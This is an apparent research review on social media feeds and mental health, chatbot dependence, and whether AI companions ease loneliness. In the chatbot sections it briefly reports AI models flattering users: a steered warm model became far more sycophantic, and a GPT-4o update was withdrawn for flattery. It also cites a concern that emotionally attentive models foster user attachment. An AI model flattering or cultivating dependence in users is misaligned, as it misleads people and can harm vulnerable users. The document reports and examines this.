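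The pooled effects are roughly three or four times the size of the Facebook effect in the election trial. Part of the gap may be real, since students may be more sensitive than older adults and some trials restricted every platform at once. Participants' expectations probably also contribute. The psychologist José César Perales noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* that participants always know whether they have given up social media, and people who expect to feel better may report that they do. Journals are also more likely to publish small trials with striking results, although May and colleagues adjusted for this.

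For adults in general, the election trial deserves more weight than the newest meta-analysis because it had more than four times as many participants as the meta-analysis's 35 experiments combined. The meta-analysis also estimates that a short-term global reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, but this extrapolates a long way from a few weeks of data on mostly college-aged volunteers.

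### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another from 2004. This created a natural experiment on what happens when a whole community joins, which trials of individuals quitting can't show. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the opening dates to a long-running survey of students. It compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting.

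Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The researchers' evidence suggested that the main reason was social comparison, with students feeling worse about themselves when they saw how well everyone else seemed to be doing.

This method assumes that student mental health at colleges with early access would otherwise have followed the same trend as at the rest. Harvard got access first, and if students at elite colleges were already growing unhappier for other reasons, that decline could look like an effect of Facebook.

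The study also doesn't measure the effects of ranking. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the site at that time had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, so the harm to those students did not come from an engagement-ranked feed.

| Evidence | People | Length | Effect of using social media less, or of gaining access | People in 100 who cross the old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
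| 2020 election trial, Facebook | 17,802 | 5 extra weeks | Emotional state 0.060 better | 2.4 |
| 2020 election trial, Instagram | 13,480 | 5 extra weeks | Emotional state 0.041 better | 1.6 |
| 2018 Facebook trial | 1,637 | 4 weeks | Wellbeing 0.09 better | 3.6 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 in 35 experiments | Mostly 1 to 3 weeks | Depression 0.22 better | 8.7 |
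| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 in 32 articles | Varied | Wellbeing 0.17 better | 6.7 |
| May and colleagues | 1,491 in 10 trials | Varied | Depression 0.25 better | 9.9 |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Students at US colleges | Rollout from 2004 | Mental health 0.085 worse | 3.4 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and the figures in the last column are calculated assuming a bell curve. The counts for the election trial include only people who completed its final survey.

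### Changing the feed and keeping the app

The best test of ranking itself is a seven-week trial on X, in which Gauthier and colleagues compared the platform's algorithmic feed with a chronological one and also measured participants' wellbeing. Wellbeing ended up 0.033 standard deviations lower among people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and 0.010 lower among people who moved the other way. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

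The second result, for turning the algorithm off, is more precise because three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed. Based on a margin of error calculated from the published p-value, turning the algorithm off is unlikely to have improved wellbeing by more than about 0.03 standard deviations, which is about half the benefit of leaving Facebook. The margin for turning the algorithm on is wider, so harm of up to about 0.10 standard deviations is still possible.

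But turning an algorithm off doesn't undo all its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow new accounts, and that they kept following them afterwards, so the algorithm still influenced what a chronological feed showed them. The trial also covered only X, where politics takes up much of the feed, so its result may not hold for Instagram or TikTok.

The six-month trial of alternative rankings by Stray and colleagues also found no change in wellbeing. It used the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. A separate question in people's feeds asked whether reading the platform that day made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The new rankings made no detectable difference to the answers, but few people answered it. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed the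 final survey, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

A trial around the 2020 election also gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The main findings concern behaviour and political attitudes, so they don't show whether ranking affects mood.

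Ranking affects how people feel while reading. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, sadness rose slightly (by 0.09 standard deviations), and so did anxiety (by 0.12). Happiness rose about as much, so the algorithm seems to have picked more emotional tweets of every kind. These reactions may fade within minutes, which would explain why longer trials don't detect them. They could still build up in a few people whose feeds are much gloomier than average.

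### How a feed could amplify distress

A feed might become gloomy because ranking systems treat time spent on a post as a sign of interest. Someone who has just been through a break-up may stop at a video about loneliness because it describes their own life. The software records a long view and predicts that they will watch similar videos, then raises that estimate if they do. It can't distinguish someone who enjoys a video from someone who is upset by it and can't look away.

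A small preference can grow quickly in this way. Suppose that 5% of a person's feed is sad, that they watch sad videos for one and a half times as long as others, and that after each session the software reallocates the feed in proportion to viewing time. If *s* is the current share of sad videos, the next share is:

next share = 1.5*s* / (1.5*s* + (1 − *s*))

The share rises to about 29% after five sessions and 75% after ten, even though the person's taste has not changed. These numbers are invented, and in practice the rise slows or stops because real systems usually mix in other topics and people get bored.

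Journalists and campaigners have looked for this loop by running test accounts. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts that revealed their assigned interests only by lingering on certain videos. One account lingered on sad videos, and after less than 40 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

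Amnesty International tested accounts posing as 13-year-olds for *Driven into Darkness* (2023). After five or six hours, nearly half the videos shown to automated accounts set up to show an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the rate for accounts without that interest. When researchers ran accounts by hand and rewatched such videos, more than half the videos in the feed were about mental health struggles within 20 minutes. Some romanticised or encouraged suicide.

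These audits are good evidence that TikTok's feed could quickly narrow this far, but they don't show how often this happens to real people. A scripted account pursues one theme more persistently than most people do, which was TikTok's objection to the Journal's test. The runs lasted minutes or hours, and TikTok may have changed its ranking since. Some videos about depression also comfort people or encourage them to get help. Above all, a scripted account has no mood, so audits can't show whether such a feed makes anyone more depressed. To find out, researchers would need to record real users' feeds and moods over several months.

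### Comparison and lost sleep

Feeds can also lower people's mood without showing them anything sad. Social comparison was the leading explanation in the college study. If that explanation is right, people who already feel bad about themselves should benefit most from quitting. People who started out unhappier did benefit more in the 2018 Facebook trial, but in the much larger 2020 trial, people who started below the median for emotional state did not benefit significantly more than those above it.

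Another possible cause is lost sleep. In *Social media use and adolescent sleep patterns* (2019), Scott, Biello and Woods examined survey data on nearly 12,000 British teenagers. Those who used social media for at least five hours a day had about twice the odds of falling asleep after 11 p.m. on school nights, compared with average users. The survey was cross-sectional, so some of these teenagers may have been scrolling because they couldn't sleep.

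Chronological feeds can also make people envy their friends and keep them up late. Engagement ranking could make both problems worse if it selects the most enviable photos or makes the app harder to put down, but the trials of chronological feeds have not tested this directly.

### The dispute over adolescents

Most experiments on social media involve adults, although the public debate is mostly about teenagers. In 2026 Monika Lind, Candice Odgers and colleagues reviewed 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media. None included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog. Researchers studying younger teenagers therefore have to rely on surveys, national trends and guesses about how far results from adults apply.

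The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. They point out that the rise began as these products spread and was steepest among girls, and that heavy users are more often depressed. In the 2026 *World Happiness Report*, Haidt and Zachary Rausch concluded that social media is not safe for adolescents. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large review of longitudinal studies that linked heavy digital media use among children and teenagers to more depression, behavioural problems and substance use.

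Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, also psychologists, doubt that the evidence supports so large a claim. Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt replied that this average combined social media with television and other screen use, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book, Odgers argued that young people who are already struggling may use social media more, or differently.

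Allcott and colleagues checked what they would have concluded from surveys alone, without an experiment, first by comparing heavier and lighter users and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave wrong answers in unpredictable directions, and sometimes made a harm look like a benefit or the reverse. If the same is true of teenagers, a correlation between social media and depression, whatever its size, is weak evidence about whether social media harms them.

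Haidt's best argument against relying on trials is that they remove one person at a time. A 14-year-old who quits alone may feel left out because her friends are still online. If the whole class quit, she would miss much less and might see more of them in person. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ if many users left together. The college study is the closest test of this, since whole campuses gained access at about the same time. Its effect was only slightly larger than the effect found when individuals quit Facebook, but the students were older and the site was far simpler than today's.

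National trends are consistent with social media contributing to distress, but they don't show how much it contributes. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram for five weeks had an effect about 17% as large in this age group. Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of the worsening, because five weeks without an app is very different from growing up with it.

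In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, the lawyer Paloma Llaneza also questioned Odgers's impartiality, noting that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on young people and families. She also called the 2026 review inconsistent for dismissing trials on adults as a basis for banning teenagers from social media, then using them to argue that the effects are small. This second criticism is fair. If results from adults don't apply to 13-year-olds, they can't be used to argue that restrictions fail to help them. Perales tends to agree with the review's conclusions, but called it an informed opinion piece because it did not search for or grade studies systematically.

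The two sides agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Haidt and Twenge accept that the correlations in surveys are modest. The sceptics accept that some young people come to harm online, and Lind wrote that instead of taking things away, "we should make things better". In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski and colleagues themselves found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at some ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. The two sides still disagree, partly about how much proof governments need before they set age limits.

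An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that 95% of people are unaffected and 5% are worse off by 1.2 standard deviations (0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06). A drop that large would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the unhappiest eighth. Many people would need help only in the second case.

Comparing broad groups, such as people above and below the median, would probably miss such a small minority. Some people may also benefit, such as isolated people who have found friends online, and their gains would partly offset other people's losses in the average. Researchers could look for the minority by recruiting people who are already depressed or whose feeds have filled with self-harm content, randomly assigning changes to their feeds and measuring their mood repeatedly. Such a trial would need careful safeguards because its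 participants would be those most at risk.

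## Do people become dependent on chatbots?

Psychologists treat a growing gap between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it as a sign of dependence, because enjoyment no longer explains why the person keeps coming back. For example, a gambler may still strongly want to play slot machines long after they stop enjoying it.

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on drugs, which Robinson and Berridge (2024) review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They concluded that dopamine, a brain chemical that scientists once assumed produced pleasure, drives wanting, not liking. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain areas never ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips when given something sweet. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without enjoying it more.

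In their theory, repeated drug use makes this system over-react in vulnerable people, especially to reminders of the drug. The change can last months or years after they quit, which would explain why some relapse long after withdrawal has passed. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

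Chatbot researchers use this distinction but not the brain measurements. They rely mainly on what people say about how much they enjoy the conversations and how they feel when the conversations end.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence comes from two randomised trials that Kirk and colleagues ran in 2025 with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

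To vary how strongly the chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with the user, the researchers used Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose inner workings outsiders can alter. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one businesslike, the researchers found a list of numbers that they could add to the model's own to make warm replies more likely, or subtract to make businesslike replies more likely. By changing how much they added or subtracted, they created five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 as the unaltered model.

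At the warm settings, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and life experiences, confided in users and showed interest in them. At the cold settings, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers set the style by steering the model instead of giving it written instructions, which users can override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

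The method used to make the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% across a range of warmth slightly wider than the one in the trial. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably also received more agreement, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British government policy. In a third random assignment, they gave some chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results.

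People initially rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so less than half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm chatbots. Participants never found the warm chatbots more helpful than the cold ones.

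To measure wanting, the researchers asked people every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with warm chatbots. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with warm chatbots. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by their chatbot.

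However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished" meant finished until Monday, but on the last Friday it meant finished for good. The increase may therefore be a reaction to the ending rather than a sign of attachment that grew steadily all month.

The effects peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5. People liked the warmest chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because such strong emotion from a machine put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released from 2023 to 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.3, fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects.

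At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took time and, because pay was fixed, earned them nothing extra, but 44% still did it. Some were probably being polite, as people often are to machines. Goodbyes were less common in the trial with a single conversation, where the reported odds ratio of 2.02 implies a rate of about 28%. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because people also often said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

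Growing attachment is more worrying here because the relationship had no measurable benefit for psychosocial health. Emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was the same with warm and cold chatbots. Social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Warm chatbots did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with cold ones, but this effect shrank over the month.

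People who discussed personal matters also ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people who had only one conversation, the personal group's emotional health was about the same and the politics group's was better. This comparison was again not randomized, but it suggests that people who talked about their feelings with a chatbot every day missed out on an improvement rather than being directly harmed.

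### How many more people showed signs of dependence?

Averages can hide large differences in how people react, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

The researchers regard the last pattern as a signal of dependence. To express how much a chatbot's behaviour affected it, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must have an exposure for one extra person to show the outcome:

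number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

A smaller number therefore means a larger effect. The number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, so warmth led about 4 extra people in every 100 to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The number was 11, or about 9 extra people in every 100, for warm chatbots used for personal conversations compared with cold ones used for politics. The last column below gives the approximate risks that these figures and the published odds ratios imply.

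| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Extra people per 100 | Approximate share with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of cold | 23 | 4 | 25% instead of 21% |
| Personal topics instead of politics | 23 | 4 | 25% instead of 21% |
| Warm and personal instead of cold and political | 11 | 9 | 27% instead of 18% |

About 18% of the people who spent a month discussing government policy with a cold chatbot also fitted the pattern. It is hard to believe that so many of them had become dependent on it. The classification is based only on the direction of two trends, so it would include someone who got slightly bored and then felt a little sad that the study was over. The extra 4 or 9 people are better evidence of dependence than the overall 23%, because boredom and the end of the study affected every group.

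Even for those extra people, the pattern is not a diagnosis, because the classification doesn't cover loss of control or damage to a person's life. The study also set the length of the conversations and paid people to have them, so it could not show whether anyone would lose control of their use. It is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make some people want it more and enjoy it less. It doesn't show what happens after four weeks, or to people who can talk to a chatbot for as long as they like.

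### How dependence looks and feels

Some chatbot users say online that they feel unable to stop. Researchers at the University of British Columbia examined 334 Reddit posts for six components of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for more use over time, distress on stopping, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and some said chatbot use had harmed their work, studies or relationships. One user reported chest pain when not chatting.

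The posts fell into three main groups. Some people were absorbed in role play and fantasy worlds, some treated the chatbot as a close friend or partner, and others couldn't stop asking it questions. The last group shows that someone can feel unable to stop using a chatbot without feeling any affection for it. The researchers looked for posts about addiction, so their study can't show how common these experiences are.

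Emotional dependence can also include a sense of duty. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed posts by users of the companion app Replika and found that some felt their chatbot had needs and emotions that they had to look after. These users might open the app because they think the chatbot is lonely, even if they would rather do something else.

Researchers can see how often such behaviour occurs by studying users' conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations donated for the study by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It defines overreliance as turning to a chatbot for comfort in a way that is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens the person's ability to make their own decisions. Heavy use alone is not enough, so someone who chats every evening but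 still sees friends and makes up their own mind would not meet the definition.

At least one behaviour associated with overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm, such as withdrawal from other people, appeared in 10.5% of conversations (12 of 114). Most conversations with some overreliance therefore showed no signs of harm. Nguyen and colleagues also found that no single behaviour was reliably associated with harm. Combinations mattered more, such as distress together with deferring to the chatbot and having little other support.

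These percentages could be too low, because trouble at work or at home appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it. Half the people in the donated collection also contributed no more than 47 turns of conversation, which makes long-term patterns hard to see. The percentages could also be too high, because people who agree to donate their chats may be unusually attached to their companions.

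Young adults who say they are dependent on chatbots often mean something different from what standard dependence scales measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but on average this group disagreed with the items on those scales, including the statement that they could not bear to lose access.

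Most of them described handing over tasks and decisions to chatbots. They used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for everyone else, but their sessions were not significantly longer. One programmer felt their coding skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, although practical and emotional needs sometimes overlapped. One participant felt the need to consult a chatbot before making a decision and to talk to one when anxious.

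The mismatch could mean that the scales miss a real kind of dependence, or that young people use the word loosely. Someone who can no longer start an essay without ChatGPT has a problem, but it differs from being unable to bear a chatbot's absence, and a questionnaire about emotional need may not detect it. The sample may also lean towards people with the first problem, since the researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, recruited some participants through a newsletter for interns.

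### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot without much warning, and users' reactions show how attached some of them have become. In early 2023, Replika's maker cut back its romantic features. Many users were "distraught" and felt a "profound sense of loss", according to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). The app was still running, so they were mourning a change in how the chatbot responded to them. Nguyen and colleagues note that when another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

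The same thing happened with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as its default model in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest that followed under the hashtag #keep4o. Users called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and found its successors "cold" and "robotic". OpenAI restored the model for paying users, then withdrew it in February 2026.

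*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments from the first days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A Japanese user who had thought of the old model as a friend wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." Other people complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself, which might have annoyed them even if they had no emotional attachment to GPT-4o. The size of the protest is therefore a poor guide to how many users were grieving.

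Grief over losing a chatbot shows that a person was attached to it, but not that the attachment was unhealthy. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a support service, and partly a matter of consumer protection. People may be upset to lose a daily source of comfort even if it was good for them. To tell whether they were harmfully dependent, a researcher would need to know what their lives were like before the chatbot disappeared.

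Strong attachment can still lead users to defend a product that may be bad for them. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that tuning a model to be emotionally attentive could lead its users to oppose its retirement. That could make it hard for a company to replace an unsafe model with a safer one.

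Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) offer an explanation for such strong reactions in *Tool or Companion?*, published in *JMIR Mental Health*. People normally help to calm one another. A chatbot can soothe a person at any hour without getting tired or needing comfort in return. The researchers suggest that someone who gets used to this may find it harder to return to human relationships, with their delays and demands. They call the process asymmetric coregulation.

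They present this as a hypothesis, and their paper reviews other people's research without adding new data. The grief of Replika and GPT-4o users is consistent with it, but people also grieve for things that never made friendship harder, such as pets. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that warm chatbots damaged social health, although a month of ten-minute conversations is a weak test of a process that might take years.

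Maurich Novelli and colleagues recommend that companies present chatbots as tools, not companions. They think a chatbot with clear limits could still help people keep a journal or track their symptoms. Presenting chatbots this way might well reduce romantic attachment and the feeling of duty that some Replika users describe. It would do less for the 74 people who called themselves dependent in the study by Milton and colleagues, since few of them used chatbots for companionship.

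### Is it addiction?

There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, but researchers already measure it. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) report in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" had been published by early 2025, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They warn that such scales can make ordinary behaviour look like illness. For example, an office worker who uses ChatGPT all day and gets irritable when it goes down might seem to show both preoccupation and withdrawal.

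Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that researchers should call a behaviour addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. They found that the research on chatbots did not meet this standard. They also worry that a premature label could lead to problems such as unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

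Two later reviews support much of this criticism. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) examined 37 studies and found that researchers often used "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. One study set out to examine reliance but dealt with emotional bonding instead. More than half recruited students, and most were cross-sectional. The studies linked compulsive use to loneliness, depression and social anxiety, but cross-sectional surveys can't show which came first.

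Yan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*. None of the review's 22 empirical studies provided strong evidence about cause and effect. Yan reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm, and argues that frequent use or emotional closeness is not enough. Yan chose and assessed all the studies alone and left out preprints, so the review may have missed some recent evidence.

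The table compares the main features of addiction with what researchers have found in chatbot users.

| Feature of addiction | Evidence from chatbot users | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting outlasts liking | A warm manner and personal topics made this pattern more common in the four-week trial | The trial measured sadness at an ending, not an urge to use the chatbot |
| Loss of control | Reddit users describe trying to quit and failing | Nobody knows how common this is |
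| Distress without it | Some users become anxious when they stop, or grieve when a model disappears | People also grieve for relationships that were good for them |
| Damage to daily life | Some users report harm to work, studies or relationships | These are people's own accounts, without a clinical assessment |
| A stronger dose has a stronger effect | The warmest chatbot was less appealing than a moderately warm one | Warmth is not the same as hours of use |

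Kirk and colleagues point to the last row as a difference from substance addiction, where a larger dose usually deepens dependence. The comparison is imperfect because they varied the chatbot's personality, not how long people talked to it. If a personality puts people off, that may be little evidence about whether chatbots are addictive. Kirk and colleagues think displacement may describe their results better than addiction does, since participants kept wanting something that did them no measurable good.

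Chatbots could be addictive even though they involve no drug and most people use them without trouble. Gambling involves no drug either, yet gambling addiction is a recognised disorder. Robinson and Berridge note that even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted. If chatbots were addictive for only a few users, a trial's averages would barely change.

The critics are therefore right that the evidence doesn't support a new diagnosis, and that attachment alone is not a disorder. But the people on Reddit who keep trying to quit and failing are describing much more than heavy use or fondness. Some of them might meet the critics' own standard if a clinician examined them. The same help also won't suit everyone. A person who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot may need help to cut down, while a person whose companion has just been deleted may need the kind of support that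 people get after other losses.

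## Do chatbots relieve loneliness or replace human company?

On average, people feel less lonely straight after talking to a friendly chatbot. Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want. A chat at bedtime can ease the feeling without changing how many people the user sees the next day. If the user would otherwise have phoned a friend, the chat may leave them with less company. Results can therefore differ between experiments that measure loneliness minutes after a conversation and those that measure it weeks later.

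### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested for this relief in several experiments. In one, online workers spent 15 minutes texting with an AI companion called Jessie, texting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers told a further group that Jessie was human, and from that group analysed only those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

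| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion, known to be AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Companion, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, although the groups were too small to show that the two are equally effective. The stranger was another paid participant, a much weaker comparison than a friend. The fall in loneliness after watching YouTube could be due to chance.

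In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an improved version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness each day. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average chat, from 36.6 to 30.7, but most of that relief seems to have gone by the next day. The chatbot users' average of 36.6 before their chats was no better than the scores of the group without a chatbot, which fell from 37 on day two to 33 on day five. The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

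The relief depends heavily on how the chatbot talks. De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a companion chatbot and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, and it didn't change with a chatbot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant.

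Participants who rate their loneliness just before and just after a chat may guess what the researchers hope to find. To check this, the researchers ran a final experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards, and companion users still reported less loneliness than the comparison group.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weeks of daily chats would reduce loneliness. They recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, a time when many people are lonely. Every day, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, wrote one sentence in a journal or chatted with Sam, a bot designed to behave like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

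Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot, Sam, eased loneliness no more than journaling did. In the short term, though, students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. De Freitas and colleagues also found a benefit straight after a chat.

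Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages. Li suspects that students texting Sam lacked the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to return support when texting a person, and helping someone may make people feel that they matter.

There are also more ordinary explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the student pairs met briefly face to face before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. A fellow student can also become a friend on campus and introduce you to other people. The trial is therefore better evidence for the value of meeting someone than for any special quality of human-written messages. It also doesn't show that Sam made anyone lonelier.

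### A month of daily conversations

The four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT compared voices and topics but had no group without a chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues changed the emphasis of the main paper on the trial between versions. In the early version, from 2025, they stressed differences between the conditions. Voice, for example, seemed to leave people less lonely than text, although this advantage faded with heavy use. In the abstract of the later version, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. They mainly found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. The trial is therefore no longer good evidence that talking to a chatbot aloud protects people from loneliness.

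The link between heavier use and loneliness isn't evidence that one causes the other, since participants chose their own hours. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it can't account for what happens to them during the month. Suppose 10 of 100 participants go through a break-up, and 8 of them become heavy users, along with 12 of the other 90. Then 40% of heavy users (8 of 20) have had a break-up, compared with 2.5% of light users (2 of 80). The heavy users would end the month lonelier even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

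In a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The chatbot group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants, and the chatbot group also spent less time with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. They nevertheless described their AI conversations as pleasant.

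This trial is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier. But it had no comparison group that kept a diary or talked to a person about their problems every day, so the harm may have come partly from dwelling on personal matters. Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". People who choose to have such conversations might also react differently from people asked to have them by researchers.

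A smaller trial seems to disagree. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant effect on social health overall. But a trial this small can easily miss a modest effect. With two equal groups, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly:

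smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 / number of people)

The smallest effect a trial could reliably detect is 0.41 standard deviations with 183 people and 0.05 with 12,365. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the French trial's registration, gives 0.06 for the 8,000 people expected to finish. The small trial could therefore have missed a harm or benefit that the French trial would detect, and the French effects could be real but small.

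Kirk and colleagues found that using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month made no clear difference to social health.

### People who chose a companion

Most trials pay people to use a chatbot they might never have tried, so these trials provide little evidence about devoted users of companion apps. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chat transcripts.

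Users' stated motives were a poor guide to how they used the app. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chats centred on emotional and social support.

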